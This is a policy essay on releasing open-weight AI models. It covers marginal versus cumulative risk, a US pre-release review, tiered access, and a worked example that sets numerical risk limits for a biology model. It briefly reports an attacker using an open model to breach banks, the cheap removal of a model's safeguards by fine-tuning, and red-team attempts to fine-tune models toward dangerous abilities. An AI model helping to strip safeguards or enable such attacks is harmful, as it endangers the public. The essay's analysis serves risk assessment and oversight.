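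The argument that releasing models helps defenders is stronger in computer security, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it, but the fix has to come before the attack. The House committees cited reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using an open-source hacking tool with a model from DeepSeek. This is a case of misuse, but it doesn't show the marginal risk, since the attacker might have succeeded with a closed model or older tools.

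### A government review without open models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). The White House showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered only closed models and included a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

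The exclusion spared open developers a delay, but some of them wanted the review. Fortune (2026) reported that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, and that the exclusion also covered the Chinese models that worried Washington most. A voluntary American review would probably have missed those models anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

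Within days, officials were reconsidering. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report by the magazine WIRED that open models would join the review once they matched the most advanced closed ones. The Chinese news site ifeng Tech, summarising the same report, said officials worried that businesses might avoid open models if only closed ones could get the government's approval, but also that a review of up to 30 days could slow open developers down.

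By early December the White House does not appear to have announced the change. Other parts of the government had moved in several directions:

- Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Congress advanced a different bill to promote US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).
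- The administration had not blacklisted Chinese open-model developers over claims that they copied American models, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* in October.

Lobbying continued on 2 December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

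The government tests some open models, but it may do so after they are public. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is dated 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. The assessment could inform users and defenders, but it came too late to affect the decision to release.

The government has much more power over a closed model than over an open-weight one such as GLM-5.2, which nobody could switch off worldwide. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

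### Release in tiers

Governments and developers have options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model private. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would stay fully open. Credentialed researchers could download more dangerous ones, and other people could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

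They want government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds and tests. They recommend the safety case, a document in which a developer states exactly what it claims about a model's safety and gives the evidence and reasoning for it. The earlier cases of census data, gpt-oss and pathogen data suggest what a safety case might have to contain for each tier:

| Tier | Who gets what | Evidence the developer might need |
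|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone can download the weights | Independent teams fail to make the model dangerous by fine-tuning it, with a margin for better methods later |
| Verified access | Approved researchers can download the weights | The researchers can keep the weights secure, and the harm from a leak would be tolerable |
| Sandbox | Users can run and adapt the model but not take it away | Users cannot extract the weights, and the developer can detect misuse and stop it |
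| No outside access | Only the developer's staff can use the model | None for release, but the developer must still show that it can prevent theft |

The second tier needs almost as much evidence as the first because of the risk of a leak. The sandbox is easier to justify, since the developer can end access after a mistake. But it costs money to run, and Özcan and colleagues expect developers who value openness to help pay for such systems. They also say these developers could do more to help people use existing open models, instead of always releasing stronger ones.

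Z.ai tried a version of staged release in August 2026. It announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains, and Z.ai then published the weights for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no end date for that requirement.

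The two-week delay gave defenders a small head start. But a delay before full release on a fixed date protects people only if the developer is willing to cancel the release when the results are bad. The House committees later cited a US developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview, a closed American model, had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimated that someone could remove the open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

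### Ten increases of 5%

Marginal risk is a useful measure for a single decision. If a model adds nothing to what attackers can already do, withholding it deprives users of it without protecting anyone. Wallace and colleagues warned that the measure becomes a problem when many developers use it one after another, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

Suppose the harm people can expect from open models each year has a score of 100. Ten developers release models in turn, and each release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before.

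| Release | Risk before | Added | Risk after | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100.0 | 5.0 | 105.0 | 5% |
| 4th | 115.8 | 5.8 | 121.6 | 22% |
| 7th | 134.0 | 6.7 | 140.7 | 41% |
| 10th | 155.1 | 7.8 | 162.9 | 63% |

If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the risk by 5%, the risk goes from 100 to 100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 162.9. It rises by more than 50% because each 5% applies to a larger amount than the one before. A regulator that refused any release adding more than 10% would allow all ten, but would refuse a single release that raised the risk from 100 to 163. A developer could take advantage of this by releasing a large improvement in several parts.

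Open models do overtake each other this quickly. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model at hacking in June 2026, then CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed it, and by September a newer model from Z.ai was in the lead. Nobody has measured how much each model added to the risk of an attack, so each increase may have been larger or smaller than 5%.

The total doesn't have to rise. If better defences removed 5% of the risk after each release, the score would change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 per release and be about 97.5 after ten. The second of two similar models can also add almost nothing, because their risks overlap. The signatories of Nvidia's letter could reasonably hope for both. But a regulator that looks only at marginal risk would approve the same ten releases whether the total fell slightly or rose by 63%.

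One remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of January 2025. In the example, a limit of 20% above the starting point would allow three releases and stop the fourth. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, similarly argues that governments should judge Chinese AI by what it can do, not only by how far behind it is.

A fixed baseline has its own drawback. If a regulator first looked at the total at the tenth release, it would see a 63% increase, but refusing that release would still leave an increase of 55%. The last developer would bear the whole restriction for a risk that mostly came from others. The regulator therefore needs the total to decide when to strengthen defences or tighten the rules for everyone, and the marginal increase to estimate what refusing one model would achieve.

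### Why there is no budget for models

Under a privacy-loss budget, an agency adds up the privacy loss from all its releases, including those that reveal very little. No organization appears to keep a similar total for open models.

Privacy loss has a unit and a proven rule for adding it up, but model risk has neither. Adding a 60% score on a hacking test to a 40% score on a biology test does not measure total danger. A second model adds little risk if it has the same dangerous ability as the first, but two models that each supply what the other lacks are more dangerous together than separately. The total risk also changes without new releases, as attackers learn to use old models better and defenders fix weaknesses.

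A budget also depends on control over releases. The Census Bureau has that control because it holds the confidential records and decides what to publish from them. But many companies in several countries train models, and none can stop the others from releasing theirs. If the US government set a budget for American developers, Chinese releases could use it up. The government would then have to either block American models that added little risk or ignore its own limit.

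A rough account would still be possible. NTIA's proposed thresholds could track the total ability available in open models for one danger at a time, such as hacking. AISI and CAISI already test some of the leading open models for this. Their results don't directly measure harm, but a government could decide in advance how to respond when open models reached a certain level of ability.

### If others will release anyway

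A developer can object, often plausibly, that refusing to publish would change very little because someone else will soon publish a similar model. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. They compare Anthropic's closed model Opus 4, which the company thought might help people create dangerous weapons, with an open DeepSeek model that scored higher on general tests.

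Withholding a model achieves less the sooner and more certainly others publish an equally dangerous one. Suppose a developer considers the next 24 months. If it publishes now, attackers have the model for the whole period. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that a rival publishes an equally dangerous model after four months and a 10% chance that nobody does. Withholding the model then removes an average of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 24 = 6 months of exposure, or a quarter of the total. If the rival needed only half a month, withholding would still remove almost three months, mostly because of the 10% chance that nobody publishes.

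The developer's estimate of 90% deserves some suspicion, because a high figure supports what the developer already wants to do. Its release may also make releases by rivals more likely, by giving them a better model to build on and a precedent to cite.

A more serious version of the objection is that holding back makes things worse. If American developers stop publishing strong models, users may turn to foreign ones with weaker safeguards. This is a good reason to care about which models ordinary businesses use. The argument is less convincing when applied to deliberate attackers, because they can choose the most dangerous model available, however many safer ones there are.

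Every developer can argue that its own decision matters little. Each may be right, yet together they can produce an outcome that none of them would have chosen. A rule that applied to all of them would remove this excuse, which is why both Amodei and MacCarthy want testing to cover foreign models as well as American ones.

A ban on models that failed their tests would be difficult to enforce, since people can send model files across any border. MacCarthy answers that most people get open models from a few hosting sites and run large ones on rented servers, and that many of those companies are subject to US law. The ban would therefore keep the models from many users, though not from a foreign government or a criminal group with its own hardware. Both he and Amodei conclude that China would have to take part. Amodei thinks China's cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because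 an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

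## A release decision worked through with numbers

A developer could follow a statistical agency's steps before publishing a model's weights. Suppose a nonprofit laboratory has built a biology model that helps researchers design vaccines, enzymes and hardier crops. Its training data included anonymised case reports on hospital patients. The laboratory and its figures are hypothetical, and several of the figures would be uncertain for a real model.

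### Naming the harm and the attacker

The laboratory first lists two harms. Someone might use the model to identify one of the patients, or to help start an outbreak that kills 10,000 people.

The attackers would be different. A relative or colleague who knows roughly when the patient was in hospital might look for them in the data. In the census test, nearly all the claims were about people the intruders knew. For the outbreak, the laboratory imagines a small group with some training in biology, $1 million and the skill to fine-tune a model. It has to assume that this group will remove the model's refusals.

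The laboratory also sets its limits now, before it has results that might tempt it to relax them. For the risk to the patient, it adopts the drug regulators' conventional limit of 0.09, which amounts to hiding each person in a group of 11. For the risk of an outbreak, it needs a limit that depends on the number of deaths, and it can take one from safety regulation.

### What 18 failed attempts can prove

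The laboratory hires six outside teams. Each makes three attempts to train the model to do a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one, and all 18 attempts fail.

If each attempt independently had a 15% chance of success, all 18 would fail with probability 0.85¹⁸ ≈ 5%. The result therefore rules out success rates above about 15% at 95% confidence, meaning that a higher rate would have produced at least one success in at least 95% of such tests. It does not rule out lower rates. For n attempts that all fail, the highest rate p not ruled out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large.

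| Independent attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 32 | 9% |
| About 300 | 1% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% |

ONS learned a lot from 18 people because its intruders often succeeded. A run of failures reveals much less about rare successes. Suppose the laboratory had thought attackers were equally likely to have a success rate of 20% or zero. After 18 failures, the probability it gives to the 20% rate should fall from 50% to about 2%. If the two possible rates had been 1% and zero, the probability of the 1% rate would fall only to 45%.

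The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but a team's three attempts share the same people and methods. If a team that fails once would always fail again, the 18 attempts provide only as much evidence as six independent ones, and success rates up to 39% remain plausible. All six teams may also have relied on the same published training method and missed the same weakness.

The teams are also not typical of future attackers. They had a deadline, obeyed the law and used the tools available at the time. Future attackers can wait for better tools and study published accounts of what failed. Running more attempts today cannot fix this, because no one can sample future attackers now.

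### One limit for two harms

The laboratory can compare the two harms by multiplying three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × people harmed by each success

Suppose it applied the 9% limit to both:

| Illustrative figures | Patient exposed | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 0.01 (one a century) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 9% | 9% |
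| Successes per year | 0.09 (one in 11 years) | 0.0009 (one in about 1,100 years) |
| People harmed by each success | 1 exposed | 10,000 killed |
| Expected harm per year | 0.09 people exposed | 9 deaths |

A success rate of 9% would expose about one patient every 11 years, a real harm that a hospital might reasonably tolerate for a useful medical model. For the outbreak, the same limit would allow an average of nine deaths a year, even though attempts are 100 times rarer. Reducing that average to 0.09 deaths a year, to match the rate of patient exposures, would require a success rate of 0.09%, and even this treats a death as no worse than an exposed medical record.

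The average is also a poor description of the outbreak. In most centuries nobody would die, and then 10,000 people would die at once.

### How safety regulators limit rare disasters

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain, including at chemical plants where one accident could kill many people. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are too high whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks are low enough that the regulator seldom asks for further measures to reduce them. Tolerable risks fall between these two, and people put up with them in return for some benefit.

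Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation stresses in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that "tolerability does not mean acceptability". People are content to leave an acceptable risk as it is, but an operator has to keep reducing a tolerable one until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

For a member of the public, HSE's tolerable region runs from a 1 in a million to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and risks below it are broadly acceptable. In a country of 10 million people, nine expected deaths a year is an average risk of 0.9 in a million per person, which is just inside the broadly acceptable region, so these limits on individual risk would not reflect the danger of the outbreak. HSE recognises that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society will not accept.

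For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE therefore uses F–N curves, which plot the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people against N. HSE considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at one major industrial site intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This limit comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

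HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which was written for inspectors of major chemical sites and which HSE has since withdrawn, extends this point into a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer:

highest tolerable frequency = 1/5,000 × 50/N

For 10,000 deaths, this gives one in a million per year. At a 9% success rate, the outbreak would happen 900 times as often.

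Regulators disagree about where to draw such a line. ONR's upper target for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 per year, a tenth of what HSE's line would allow. ONR's lower target, below which it will not usually press for improvements, is 1 in 10 million per year.

HSE warns that its limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit risks such as a dam burst or a stadium crush. An open-weight model is even less like a chemical plant than a dam is. The laboratory uses the limit because it has nothing better, and HSE gives roughly the same reason for using F–N curves. The limit applies to a single site, or here a single model, so the combined risk from many releases could exceed it even if each release meets it.

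### Comparing the model with the limits

The patient's risk is fairly easy to check, because the laboratory can compare the testers' guesses with the true records. If testers independently try to identify 32 patients and fail every time, the laboratory can rule out an average success rate above 9%. It would still need to check patients with unusual histories separately.

The outbreak is harder because a group that gets good answers from the model still has to carry out the work. Suppose one group tries each century, and a group with the model's help has a 1% chance of completing the rest of the work. The 18 failures are consistent with a chance as high as 15% of getting that help, so the highest plausible frequency is 0.01 × 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.000015 per year, or about one outbreak every 67,000 years, which is 15 times the limit.

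The laboratory therefore pays for 300 attempts on the full model and 300 on a version trained without data on human viruses. On the full model, 12 attempts (4%) succeed. At that rate, there was about a 48% chance that all 18 of the original attempts would fail and the first test would miss the flaw.

It also measures utility, using tasks that its intended users care about:

| Illustrative figures | Full model | Filtered model |
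|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 12 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Estimated frequency of an outbreak | 1 in 250,000 per year | Up to 1 in 1 million per year |
| Score on vaccine design | 80% | 55% |
| Score on crops and enzymes | 85% | 84% |

The risk from releasing the full model is four times the limit, while the risk from the filtered model is exactly at the limit. If better tools doubled the attackers' success rate, or if two groups tried each century instead of one, the filtered model's risk would be twice the limit.

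Filtering also deprives vaccine researchers of much of what they wanted, and slower work on vaccines could lead to deaths. HSE similarly notes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more. A full comparison would estimate the lives the model might save as well as those it might endanger.

The laboratory would still have a duty under HSE's framework after meeting the limit. At one outbreak in a million years, the expected loss is 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.1 over ten years. The withdrawn guidance valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that operators facing the highest tolerable risks should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. On those figures, the laboratory should pay up to 0.1 × £1.65 million × 10 = £1.65 million for a measure that removed the remaining risk.

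On this evidence, the laboratory should not publish either set of weights. It can let vetted vaccine researchers use the full model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. It can also commission stronger attacks on the filtered model and reconsider publishing that model's weights if the attacks fail.

### Recording who accepted the rest

Offering the model on a server still leaves some risk. The laboratory should record its limits, when it set them, the test results, which inputs were guesses, and what new evidence would make it reconsider the decision. It should also name the person or committee that accepted the remaining risk, preferably one that did not build the model. Ministers answerable to Parliament accepted the risk at Canvey Island, but a laboratory's board has no comparable authority over everyone an outbreak might reach.

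The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to keep much of this record. Signing is voluntary, and the Code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, so a specialised biology model would probably fall outside it. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must:

- define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached;
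- explain how it uses those levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable;
- add a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in capability and safeguards that people get around;
- release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable;
- report to the EU's AI Office why they are acceptable, how it made the decision and what would invalidate its reasoning.

None of these requirements includes a numerical limit on risk. A company must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but an estimate of "moderate" is enough. The Code's example of a quantitative estimate is "X-Y%" combined with "X-Y EUR damage", with no values filled in. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk is acceptable but must define it in advance, so they cannot simply adjust it when a release is due. Such a rule would have made OpenAI's unpublished thresholds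 for gpt-oss easier to judge, at least for the AI Office.

The Code also requires companies to divide responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. That should make it easier to identify who at a company accepted a risk, though it doesn't settle whether the company was entitled to accept it for other people.

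Under the Code, if a risk becomes unacceptable after release, the company should restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The company could not do this reliably with open weights, so it would need a larger safety margin from the start. The Code lists withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that access to documents is not enough while companies still partly define safety by their own criteria. She wants companies to disclose that choices such as when to stop testing are decisions they made, without being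 told what to choose.

Developers' own frameworks mostly avoid numerical risk limits too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they usually set capability thresholds as proxies for the likelihood and severity of harm. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This threshold describes an ability but doesn't specify how often someone would misuse it or what rate of misuse would be too high. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework behind this threshold in August 2026.

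*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the alternative of defining limits by likelihood and severity, as HSE does, but does not propose making such limits the only test. A developer could use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs closer study and a risk limit to help decide whether to release it.

### Are the estimates too uncertain to use?

The estimate of one outbreak in a million years for the filtered model is the product of three numbers, two of which are guesses. If each of the three could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from one outbreak in a thousand years to one in a billion years. A developer who wants to release a model could choose guesses that produce a low estimate and present it as a scientific result.

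Safety regulators partly agree with this objection. ONR uses numerical targets for accidents but not for security, where the threat comes from an "intelligent adversary" whose planned actions don't suit numerical estimates. Unlike a faulty pump, an attacker might study the safety report and exploit a weakness the designers overlooked. ONR instead makes a qualitative judgement based on the government's assessment of current threats, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and how much harm an attack could do. Someone who deliberately misuses a biology model is much more like ONR's adversary than like a faulty pump.

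OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because the complexity of AI models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

A rough estimate can still be useful. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE warned inspectors that the inputs to its quick estimates of multiple-death risks could be very uncertain, and told them to treat the results as an indication of the risk, not an absolute value. Leaving out the numbers would not remove the uncertainty. A developer that releases a model after 18 failed attacks because it considers the risk "low" has accepted a success rate that could be 15%, even if it never calculated that figure.

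Rough estimates can also be good enough for comparing options. The full model is roughly four or more times as risky as the filtered one, however many groups try each century, because that number affects both models equally. Meeting the limit through testing alone, without a guess about the remaining steps, would take about 30,000 independent failures, so the laboratory would do better to study how hard those steps are.

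The strength of an estimate as a reason for a decision also depends on how far it is from the limit. An estimate 900 times over the limit is a sound reason to refuse a release, because the true figure would still be over the limit even if the estimate were 100 times too high. If the filtered model's estimate were too low by a factor of two, that model would be over the limit, so the estimate only weakly supports releasing it.
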